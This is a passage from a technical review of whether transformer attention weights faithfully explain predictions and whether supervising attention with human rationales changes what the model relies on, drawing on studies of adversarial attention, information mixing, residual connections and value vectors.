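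Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, may be ones that no trained network would produce, because a network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. They also objected that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. Finally, they argued that attention isn't an explanation when a model doesn't need it, and found that some of the datasets hardly required it. With equal weights on all words, the F1 score on AG News fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

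To meet their own first objection, they trained a complete second network to imitate the original network's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible:

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two networks' predictions, the second rewards distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ balances the two. On IMDB, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a measure with a maximum of 0.69. The weights that Jain and Wallace found separately for each text could move further for the same change in predictions, so attention can vary less freely than their method suggested.

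Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the new weights still emphasized useful words. They froze each network's attention weights and used them to average the words in a simpler model that processes each word separately. The table gives this model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | IMDB | SST | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
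| Original recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights worked best on three datasets and almost as well as the best on the fourth. The alternative weights did worse than uniform weights on IMDB and SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures some real information about which words matter.

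The same result also supports the case against attention supervision. The network trained to attend elsewhere scored 0.905 on IMDB with its own recurrent layer, but the model without context scored only 0.700 when given that network's attention weights. The recurrent layer had probably already carried information from useful words into other positions, so the network could attend to those positions and still predict well.

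This experiment closely resembles attention supervision, because both add a loss that moves attention away from where it would otherwise fall. It is therefore good evidence for the possibility claim, at least in recurrent networks. It is weaker evidence for the tendency claim, because the first term of the loss rewarded the network for keeping its old predictions, whereas attention supervision rewards correct predictions and does nothing to keep the model using the same evidence as before. The method also did not produce clearly different attention when *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried it on question answering and natural language inference.

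The test without context would be a poor way to check whether a supervised model relies on the words it attends to. Human rationales mark informative words, so weights that match them should help the simpler model either way.

### Limits from queries and keys

Bhardwaj and colleagues give a more technical version of the objection about weights that no network would produce. The theorem covers every probability distribution over the tokens, but a head can use only those that its queries and keys generate. The table of scores for a text before the softmax is $QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$, and its rank cannot exceed the key length $d_k$, usually 64.

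Taking logarithms of any alternative table of attention weights gives the scores it requires, up to a constant for each row, because adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change its softmax. The table of scores can have a rank as high as $n - 1$. If its rank exceeds 64, no choice of queries and keys can produce those weights.

To see how often this happens, Bhardwaj and colleagues took IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternatives for each that satisfied the theorem's conditions. Every alternative required a table of scores with a higher rank than the head could produce. The researchers conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the theorem suggests, though still not always unique. Their sample doesn't rule out alternatives the head could produce, because they changed every row at random, and random tables nearly always have high rank.

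The objection is weak against the usual form of attention supervision. In the last layer, only the row of weights from [CLS] affects the prediction, and a table with one row has rank at most one. The limit on rank therefore excludes no alternative for that row, provided that training can adjust the query and key matrices. The harder constraint is that the same matrices must work for every text. Each review may have a suitable alternative even if no single set of parameters can produce all of them. The theorem covers one text at a time, so it doesn't establish whether such a set exists, but the networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained did learn one set of parameters for a whole dataset.

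Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested two ways to make the weights more identifiable. One shortens the keys, which lowers the rank that the scores can reach. The other lengthens the value vectors from 64 to 512 dimensions and adds the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. This second design kept the weights unique for texts up to about 380 tokens. Neither change reduced accuracy. On IMDB, accuracy was 80.3% for the standard one-layer model with keys of length 64, 87.7% for the version with long value vectors, and 88.4% for the standard version with keys of length 1. When the weights are unique, any change in attention must change the head's output. In a deeper network, however, the weights would still apply to positions rather than words.

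### Effective and efficient attention

Another response to the theorem is to remove the part of the attention weights that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights into a component in the null space of $T$ and a component perpendicular to it. The first adds nothing to the output. They call the second effective attention:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Projection}_{\text{LN}(T)}(A)$$

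Here $\text{LN}(T)$ is the left null space of $T$. In the four-token example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.17, 0.17, 0.33, 0). The last value is zero because token 4's row in $T$ is zero. Effective attention is not a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to 1 (here they sum to about 0.67) and can be negative.

On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, raw and effective attention in BERT were identical below 64 tokens and diverged as the passages grew longer. Raw attention in the middle layers peaked at the separator token, but effective attention did not, so most of the weight on the separator had no influence on the output. In one head that Brunner and colleagues examined, removing this weight revealed a link between a verb and a pronoun 48 positions away. The pronoun refers to the same people as the verb's object.

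Training can lower a loss on raw attention by changing the attention weights in ways that don't affect the output. Supervising effective attention would prevent this if the value vectors stayed fixed, because any change in effective attention would then change the head's output. The two losses would usually be identical on texts of fewer than 64 tokens, so switching would not help with most hate speech posts and SNLI pairs.

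*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) defends attention as an explanation, using a variant called efficient attention. Naim and Asher project the weights with the column of ones included, which makes the result sum to one. Both sets of weights in the example then become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Weights that give the same output always have the same efficient attention, so they argue that it identifies what produced the prediction.

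Efficient attention can be negative, so it isn't always a probability distribution, although they also claim to prove that it is never negative. For example, if three tokens have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as value vectors and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the projection gives weights of about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. These sum to one and preserve the output of 1.15, but the third is negative.

Naim and Asher used the same kind of recurrent network as Wiegreffe and Pinter on four datasets. Replacing the original weights with efficient ones hardly changed the predictions, as the algebra requires. They also report that original and adversarial weights have nearly the same efficient attention. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, since two different outputs can lead to the same prediction, and one of their own distance measures ranged from 0.15 on AG News to 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups. Their defence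 doesn't solve the problem for attention supervision, because the loss trains the raw weights, which they accept are not unique.

### Comparing whole networks

The theorem concerns whether one output on one text determines the attention weights. A network's behaviour across all possible inputs contains far more information. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, studied networks made only of single-head attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward networks. Except in special cases, the function from inputs to outputs determines the matrices that produce the attention scores, so two such networks that agree on every input also have the same attention weights. In a related result, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that the function identifies several parallel heads once those with identical score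 matrices are merged.

In networks of this kind, a loss that changes the attention weights must change the output on some input. That input need not resemble anything in the training data, and the change may be tiny. Konda calculates what order of derivatives, taken at an input of zero, one would need to detect the last layer's scores. Third derivatives are enough for one layer, but two, three and four layers require derivatives of order 7, 19 and 55. BERT also has residual connections and feed-forward networks, which the proof excludes. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that, on any single input, the sum of the heads' outputs doesn't determine what each head contributed.

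In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared complete transformers that had learned the same task. They used sequences of brackets in which every closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. After "[", for example, the only valid closing bracket is "]". The obvious solution is to put most of the attention weight on the last unmatched opening bracket, and Wen and colleagues asked whether a transformer has to work this way.

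They analysed networks with two layers, in which the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and its depth of nesting. A matched pair has no bearing on what comes next, so its two brackets should cancel out. If they didn't, one could insert so many matched pairs that their combined effect would swamp the information about the unmatched bracket. Under mild assumptions, a network that predicts perfectly at every length must satisfy a balance condition:

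$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, (e - e') = 0$$

The vectors $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ are the first layer's outputs for a matched pair, $e$ and $e'$ are its outputs for any two closing brackets, and $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the second layer's key and query matrices. The equation means that the ratio between the attention weights on the two matched brackets is the same whichever closing bracket attends to them, so the matched brackets' weighted value vectors can cancel for every closing bracket.

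The condition fixes these ratios but leaves the rest of the attention pattern largely unconstrained. Even equal weights on all earlier brackets satisfy it. The matched pairs cancel in the average, leaving a description of the unmatched brackets, and the feed-forward network identifies the last one. Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed to equal weights, and these networks predicted more than 99% of closing brackets correctly.

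Ordinary training also produced very different attention patterns. The researchers trained two-layer networks with one head per layer from 40 random starts, on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All their networks reached at least 97% accuracy on sequences like those in training. To compare two networks, they summed the squared differences between the networks' second-layer attention weights on the same sequence. This sum averaged 2.20 for networks with information about bracket positions and 2.27 for networks without it. Random attention patterns differed by 2.85.

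A correct prediction depends on the type of the last unmatched opening bracket, so every accurate network must rely on that bracket. Yet the networks' attention patterns differed almost as much as random patterns do. This strongly supports the claim that different attention weights can produce the same output in a small transformer, although Wen and colleagues did not supervise attention. It also suggests that attention supervision often has little effect on accuracy because many attention patterns may be compatible with the same predictions.

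The attention patterns differed largely because the first layer was free to change. When the researchers restricted that layer to a fixed encoding of type and depth, the average difference between attention patterns fell to 0.24. Attention supervision normally leaves the lower layers free to change, as they were in the networks whose attention patterns varied most.

The trained networks also differed from each other more than their accuracy suggests. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets they made many more errors, especially when they strongly violated the balance condition. Wen and colleagues reduced these errors with a loss that penalised a network for changing its predictions when they placed a block of matched brackets in front of a sequence. This loss directly trains the network to ignore input that should not affect its predictions, which an attention loss does not do.

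Training can consistently find the same solution even when others are available. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes an artificial task that several arrangements of heads can solve equally well. Training consistently found the arrangement in which each head attends to its own positions, rather than those in which the heads spread their attention over shared positions. Whether a supervised classifier keeps using its old evidence may similarly depend on which solution is easiest to learn, and we cannot determine that by counting the available solutions.

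## How tokens come to carry information from other tokens

The null-space theorem keeps the value vectors fixed and changes the attention weights. A model can also satisfy the attention loss by moving other evidence into the vectors at the marked words, even in a text of two tokens.

Suppose the word that the annotator marked starts as the vector (1, 0). A spurious cue starts as (0, s), where s is +1 in positive texts and −1 in negative ones. In the first layer, the marked word gives half its attention to itself and half to the cue. The value vectors keep only the second coordinate, so they are (0, 0) for the marked word and (0, s) for the cue. The residual connection adds their average to the marked word's own vector:

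$$(1, 0) + 0.5\,(0, 0) + 0.5\,(0, s) = (1,\ 0.5s)$$

The supervised head, in a later layer, then gives the marked word all its attention and passes on (1, 0.5s). The classifier multiplies this by the readout weights (0, 2):

$$(0, 2) \cdot (1,\ 0.5s) = s$$

The supervised weights match the human rationale exactly, so the attention loss is zero. But the prediction depends only on the cue. Changing s flips the prediction, while changing the first coordinate of the marked word has no effect. With readout weights of (1, 0), the attention weights would be the same, but the prediction would depend only on the marked word.

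The example leaves out normalisation and feed-forward networks, but it proves the possibility claim for this simple network. It also covers short texts, for which the null-space theorem does not guarantee that alternative weights exist.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same problem in a system that answers questions with a chain of small modules. For the phrase "red car", one module should find the cars and the next should keep the red ones. But the vector at "car" may already contain information from "red", so a module that attends only to "car" can learn to find only red cars, which leaves the next module nothing to filter out.

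### How much of a vector comes from its own token

Brunner and colleagues measured information mixing in pre-trained BERT-base, using 408 examples from a dataset of paraphrases. They calculated how strongly the vector $e_j^l$, at position $j$ after layer $l$, responds to a small change in each input vector $x_i$. Dividing by the total response to all tokens gives each token's contribution:

$$c_{ij}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

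| Layer | Median contribution of a token to its own vector | Vectors to which another token contributes most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After the last layer, a typical token still contributes about 10% of its own vector, and the other tokens contribute almost 90%. The token's own share is about six times what it would be if all tokens contributed equally, since the examples had 58 tokens on average. Most of the context comes from nearby tokens, although distant ones contribute more in the later layers. A question mark directly after "hate" would therefore affect the vector at "hate" more than one at the far end of a long review.

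A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but reliance can concern large ones. The measure also gives the size of a contribution but not its content. In the two-token example, the marked word contributes about three-quarters of its own vector by this measure if the attention weights stay fixed, yet it has no influence on the prediction.

Brunner and colleagues published these figures in 2019, for a single model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured how much of the variance in attention's input at a position comes from the token there and how much from its context. Above the first layer of a 12-layer baseline model, the token accounted for 61% to 98%. This is much more than in BERT, but the results are not directly comparable because Brunner and colleagues measured shares of sensitivity rather than variance. In GPT-2 Medium, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) found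 that the parts of a vector due to the token and to its context point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. The paper suggests that context overwrites the token's identity from layer to layer.

Large language models also seem to learn to limit mixing. They are decoders, transformers in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Many of their heads give most of their attention to the first token, often a start marker with no meaning of its own. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this slows the spread of information between the other tokens. They changed one word in a text, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the vectors at other positions changed in Gemma 7B. These vectors changed much more when they removed the start marker.

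Barbero and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how strongly the final vector at position $j$ can respond to input token $i$, treating the attention weights as constants:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}} \bar{a}^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{a}^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar{a}^{(1)}_{k_1 i}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and each $\bar{a}$ adds up the attention weights of all heads in a layer, plus a term for the residual connection. The sum runs over every path from token $i$ to position $j$, with one step per layer. A loss on the last layer's attention affects only the factor $\bar{a}^{(L)}$, the final step of each path. If all the heads in that layer attend only to "hate", every path must pass through the position of "hate", apart from the residual connection, but a path can still begin at the question mark.

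### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that gradients measure sensitivity to an input vector but ignore the effect of the vector itself. It proposes Value Zeroing, which removes one token's contribution within a layer and measures how much another token's vector changes. To find how much token $i$ takes from token $j$, the method sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head. It leaves the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay the same. It then computes the rest of the layer and takes the cosine distance between the new output at $i$ and the original:

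$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i)$$

In the two-token example, zeroing the cue's value vector changes the marked word's output from (1, 0.5s) to (1, 0), a cosine distance of about 0.11.

The paper tested the method on sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the verb must be "do" rather than "does" because "pictures" is plural. When the target word was replaced by a mask token, pre-trained BERT chose the correct one of the two forms 96% of the time. BERT predicts from the final vector at the masked position, and the initial vector there contains no information about whether the noun is singular or plural. That information must have come from other tokens, so BERT can both mix information between tokens and use it.

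Value Zeroing attributed more of the masked vector to the deciding word than the other measures of mixing did, while raw attention weights attributed less to it than random scores did. Value Zeroing's scores for that word tended to be higher in layers where a classifier could better decode number (singular or plural) from the masked vector. The correlation across layers was 0.65, compared with 0.10 for raw attention. For three gradient methods it was between −0.86 and −0.97, and the paper concludes that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers. This result doesn't directly refute Brunner and colleagues' figures, because the three methods start from BERT's prediction, whereas Brunner and colleagues start from a hidden vector and work back to the input.

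To test faithfulness, the paper combined the scores across layers and compared them with how much the correct answer's probability fell when each input word was blanked out. Value Zeroing had the highest correlation of the methods tested, but it was only 0.26 in pre-trained BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning, so even the best of these measures of mixing only roughly indicates how much the model relies on each word.

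Value Zeroing holds the attention weights fixed, so it can also miss information that travels through them. *InversionView* (2024) found a head whose output contained information about a digit it had not attended to. The head's weights depended on the digit, so the absence of attention was informative.

### Sentiment stored at commas and periods

Changing the content at one position and observing the effect on the prediction comes closer to measuring reliance. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran such experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of decoders, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They found a direction in the vector space with positive sentiment at one end and negative sentiment at the other. Commas, periods and some nouns carried sentiment along this direction, although they express none themselves.

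In one experiment, Pythia-2.8b read short stories about two people who love or hate parties and predicted whether one of them would feel excited or nervous about a gala. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed while replacing value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They measured how much this changed the gap between the scores for the correct and incorrect answers.

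| Vectors replaced | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma | −38% |
| The comma only | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as the words that expressed the preference. The attention weights stayed the same, so the change must have come from the content of the vectors, as in the two-token example.

The effect depended on distance. Replacing the vectors at the periods that ended the phrases had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those in the phrases when no irrelevant text followed, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase.

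Tigges and colleagues then tested Pythia-2.8b on real film reviews from SST. They selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They removed the part of each vector along the sentiment direction, first at every token and then only at commas.

| Intervention | Fall in the gap between label scores | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
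|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38 |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas | 18% | 18 |
| Replace the whole vector at commas with an average | 17% | 19 |

Removing random directions at every token changed both measures by less than 1%, so the damage was specific to sentiment. The researchers conclude that nearly half of the model's accuracy due to the sentiment direction depends on commas (18 out of 38, or 47%). Measured by the gap between scores, the commas account for only about a quarter (18 out of 71), which is still a lot for tokens that no annotator would mark as a reason for the label.

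Before attention supervision, a head that attends to the comma after "I hate this movie" may already be using the content of "hate". Little attention on the marked word therefore doesn't show that the model ignores it. Supervision could move attention weight from the comma to "hate" without making the model rely more on the word.

Models differ in how much information they store at punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three decoders to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They set the vectors at periods and question marks to zero, and in a separate test set all the other vectors to zero. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the punctuation vectors were both necessary and sufficient for good performance. The same was true of only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. In GPT-2's last five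 layers, the question mark alone was sufficient. The question mark ends the prompt, where a decoder normally makes its prediction, so this may reflect its position rather than any special role for punctuation.

### Whether one vector determines the whole text

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a decoder's last vector almost surely determines the entire text. Write $r(s; \theta_T)$ for the final layer's vector at the last token of text $s$, where $\theta_T$ stands for the parameters after $T$ training steps. With probability one over the random starting parameters,

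$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s; \theta_T) \neq r(s'; \theta_T)$$

The theorem requires a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. The network's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the common activation function GELU has. The starting parameters must come from a continuous distribution, and training must use a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

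The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' vectors as a function of the model's parameters. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. This one can't be zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the two texts, such as those that make a head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first word that differs. Random starting parameters therefore have probability zero of giving both texts the same vector. A gradient step can stretch or bend regions of the parameter space, but it can't flatten them except on a set of zero volume, so the probability stays at zero during training. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of real texts in several language models and found no pair with the same last vector.

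The result extends to earlier positions. In a decoder, the vector at any token depends only on the text up to that point, so it almost surely determines all the preceding words. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) develops the argument separately for each layer. A head that attends only to "hate" can therefore receive a different vector for every possible beginning of the text. The theorem does not cover BERT, in which each position attends in both directions.

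However, the theorem guarantees only that the vectors differ, not by how much. If the first layer in the two-token example had produced (1, 0.000000001s), the vector would still determine the cue, but the classifier would need a readout weight of a billion to return s. Rounding can also erase small differences. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proved that the last vectors of certain long texts become arbitrarily close, until the difference is too small for the machine's precision. In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no identical vectors at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits. The texts hardest to tell apart also became harder to separate as they grew longer.

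Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into SIPIT, a method for recovering texts. It reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's hidden vectors without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per text. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2's last layer. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token texts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search over more candidate tokens. Common function words caused most of the failures.

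Both methods use the vectors at all positions. They work from left to right, searching at each position for the token that reproduces that position's vector given the tokens already recovered. They therefore show that vectors preserve the identity of their own tokens, but give less evidence about how much one can learn about other tokens from a single vector. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from only the last vector to future work.

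*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) tested this more directly by training a copy of a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors at all layers of the original. Across the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners and punctuation allowed the best reconstruction, while nouns and adjectives gave some of the worst. This weakens the case against attention supervision a little, because annotators often mark nouns and adjectives. But a spurious cue can be a single punctuation mark, and a vector can carry information about that mark without preserving the rest of the text.

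Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted these tokens from the models' input. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation and to 35.1% when they also deleted common function words. They interpret the fall as evidence that the tokens store context. But deleting words such as "in" and "on" can also change what a question means, which probably explains some of the fall.

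### Whether a model uses the information

The theorem and the reconstruction experiments establish that a vector contains information, but a defender of attention supervision can reply that the model need not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, makes this point about probes, which are classifiers trained to decode a property from a network's vectors. A vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

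*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a language model gave the wrong answer in a task with about 50 candidates, a probe on its final-layer vector still decoded the right answer 73.9% of the time. Amnesic probing, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) discusses, removes the decoded information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. A probe's accuracy turned out to be a poor predictor of how much the model relies on the decoded property.

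A weak probe result at a marked word would also not prove that the word's vector lacks information from other words that affects the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects changed the prediction even though probes found little information about the count in them. In the final layer, a probe could decode the count from the vectors at the objects, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction.

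This reply is a good objection to inferring the tendency claim from measurements of mixing alone. It doesn't affect the possibility claim, since the classifier in the two-token example does use the cue. And the experiments on masked words and commas showed that trained models use some of the information they mix.

A spurious cue also differs from leftover information in that it predicts the label, so training rewards the model for using it. Suppose the marked word in the two-token example starts as (r, 0), where r is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of the training texts. The cue s always matches the label. The supervised head passes on (r, 0.5s), and the readout weights start at zero. The first training step on the cross-entropy loss changes each weight in proportion to its coordinate's average product with the label, which is 0.8 for the marked word and 0.5 for the cue. After this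 step, the marked word decides every prediction.

To classify all the training texts correctly, however, the readout weights $(w_1, w_2)$ must satisfy

$$w_2 > 2\,|w_1|$$

The cue then decides every prediction. The attention loss is zero throughout, so it doesn't prevent this change. If the first layer mixed in only 5% of the cue instead of 50%, the cue's initial pull would be 0.05 rather than 0.5, and $w_2$ would have to exceed $20\,|w_1|$ for the cue to decide every prediction. Weak mixing could therefore delay reliance on the cue, perhaps until after training ends, so the tendency claim depends on how much mixing occurs.

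Brunner and colleagues also found evidence that tokens keep their identity, which supporters of attention supervision can cite. They trained a linear map from BERT's last-layer vectors back to the input vectors, and the nearest token in the same text was the correct one 93% of the time. They call this token identifiability, which is separate from whether attention weights are identifiable. A supervised head that attends to "hate" therefore probably receives information about that word, which later layers can use.

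The vector could also contain information from tokens other than "hate", because picking one token out of a few dozen may require only a small part of a 768-dimensional vector. In the two-token example, the first coordinate identifies the marked word perfectly while the second carries the cue. Brunner and colleagues found the same combination in BERT. Another token contributed more than the original one to 30% of the last-layer vectors, yet the map failed to identify the original token for only 7%.

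A token is usually the largest single contributor to its own vector, but most of the vector can still come from other tokens. For example, a contribution of only 10.7% can be the largest. Even a small contribution can determine the prediction if later layers amplify it.

All these measurements come from models without attention supervision, and supervision could change how much information mixes across tokens. If the heads that supply the prediction attend only to the marked words, the lower layers can reduce the classification loss by moving other useful evidence to those positions. The recurrent networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to attend elsewhere probably did something similar. Applying Value Zeroing at the marked words before and after attention supervision would show whether transformers do so.

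## How evidence reaches the prediction without passing through the supervised weights

A spurious cue can affect the prediction without reaching the marked words. The classifier predicts from the final [CLS] vector, which takes in information in every layer and through every head. A loss on some of the attention weights constrains only part of what enters that vector.

### The final [CLS] vector as a sum

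Each layer of BERT adds two vectors at the [CLS] position, one from attention and one from the feed-forward network. If we leave out normalisation, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use this decomposition for decoders. For the 12 layers of BERT-base it is

$$h^{(12)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} A^{(l)} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} F^{(l)}$$

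Here $h^{(0)}$ is the starting [CLS] vector, $A^{(l)}$ is the attention output of layer $l$ and $F^{(l)}$ is its feed-forward output, which makes 25 terms. The score for a label is the dot product of $h^{(12)}$ with the classifier's row for that label, so each term adds its own amount to the score. An attention output is itself a sum over heads and positions:

$$A^{(l)} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_j a_j^{(l,h)}\, f^{(l,h)}(x_j)$$

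The weight $a_j^{(l,h)}$ is the attention from [CLS] to position $j$ in head $h$. The vector $f^{(l,h)}(x_j)$ is the value vector at that position, multiplied by the head's part of the output matrix $W^O$.

A loss on the last layer's attention acts directly only on the attention weights in $A^{(12)}$. $F^{(12)}$ changes when $A^{(12)}$ does, because the feed-forward network processes the vector that attention has just updated. The other 23 terms in the sum are computed before the last layer starts, so the loss can change them only indirectly.

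Normalising the sum subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the result still splits exactly into one part per term, plus a constant. Every part is divided by the standard deviation of the whole sum, so one large term shrinks the others. BERT normalises after every addition, so a vector added in the first layer is normalised up to 24 times and one added in the last layer once or twice.

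### The residual connection

[CLS] can collect the cue in an early layer and carry it past the supervised one. Suppose [CLS] starts as (0, 0), the marked word is (1, 0) and the cue is (0, s), where s is +1 or −1 and matches the label. In an early layer, [CLS] gives half its attention to the cue and becomes (0, 0.5s). In the last layer, the supervised head gives all its attention to the marked word, and the residual connection adds the result to what [CLS] already holds:

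$$(0,\ 0.5s) + (1,\ 0) = (1,\ 0.5s)$$

With readout weights of (0, 2), the score is s, so the prediction depends only on the cue while the attention loss is zero. Here the marked word's vector contains no information about the cue. Even a network that passes no information between words could behave this way.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the residual connection carries in practice. They split the output of each attention step in pre-trained BERT-base into a part from the other tokens and a part from the token itself, including what the residual connection passes on. They then compared the lengths of the two parts:

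$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

The table gives the average share from other tokens in 992 passages from Wikipedia, as the measure takes in more of the attention step.

| What the measure includes | Share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
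| Weights and the vectors they multiply | 85.2% |
| The residual connection as well | 22.3% |
| Normalisation as well | 18.8% |

Less than a fifth of the actual output at a position comes from elsewhere in the text, whereas an estimate based on the attention weights alone would be nearly all of it. The share averaged 18.5% on film reviews, 18.3% on sentence pairs for natural language inference, and 17.5% across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starts. Attention adds relatively short vectors because the value and output matrices tend to shrink what they multiply, and because heads often put large weights on tokens with short vectors.

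Both sides of the dispute can use this result. If each layer mixes in so little context, the vector at a marked word keeps much of its own content from one layer to the next, and a head that attends to the word receives that content. But the strong residual connection that preserves the content also reduces the supervised weights' influence on the vector they update.

The low share of mixing per layer also fits the heavy mixing that Brunner and colleagues found over the whole network. If every layer kept 81.2% of what was at a position, about 8% would remain after 12 layers, close to the 10.7% they measured. This check is rough because the two measures differ and the calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks.

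The evidence for the [CLS] token is less favourable to the critics. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, [CLS] in BERT-base takes in its largest share of context in the last or second-last layer, so supervising the last layer acts at or near the point where attention influences [CLS] most. In BERT-large and both sizes of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, [CLS] takes in its largest share in the first layer, which a last-layer loss would miss. Even in BERT-base, the highest share for any token in any layer was 61.3%, which leaves at least 38.7% for content already in the token's vector. These shares compare vector lengths, however, and a short component can still decide the prediction if the classifier gives it a large weight.

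### Value vectors

The supervised head can also pass on the cue itself, even when it gives the cue little attention. A marked word with weight 0.95 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.095. A cue with weight 0.05 and a vector of length 10 contributes one of length 0.5, about five times as long. If these are the only two tokens, the mean squared error against the human rationale is 0.0025, so the attention loss would indicate almost perfect agreement.

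*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) found that BERT offsets large attention weights with short value vectors, mainly at special tokens. At the separator token, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69. This supports an earlier suggestion that a BERT head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. A supervised head could use the marked words in the same way. If their value vectors became short enough, the head would match the rationale perfectly and contribute almost nothing.

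At ordinary words, however, the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths usually stayed between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's average. Differences of that size cannot reverse attention weights of 0.95 on the marked word and 0.05 on the cue. Even in the most variable of the 144 heads, where lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, the marked word would contribute 0.91 and the cue 0.63 if the marked word had the shortest vector and the cue the longest. BERT also gives frequent tokens, including commas and periods, shorter vectors, so a cue made of common punctuation would probably start with a short one. Training would have to create the example's factor of 100, which is far larger than any difference in pre-trained BERT.

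A difference in direction could do the same with much less change. What counts for a label's score is how far each vector points along the classifier's row for that label. Suppose the vectors for the marked word and the cue both have length 1, as does the row. The cue's vector points along the row, while the marked word's vector has a component of only 0.02 in that direction. The direct contributions to the score are

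$$0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.019 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$$

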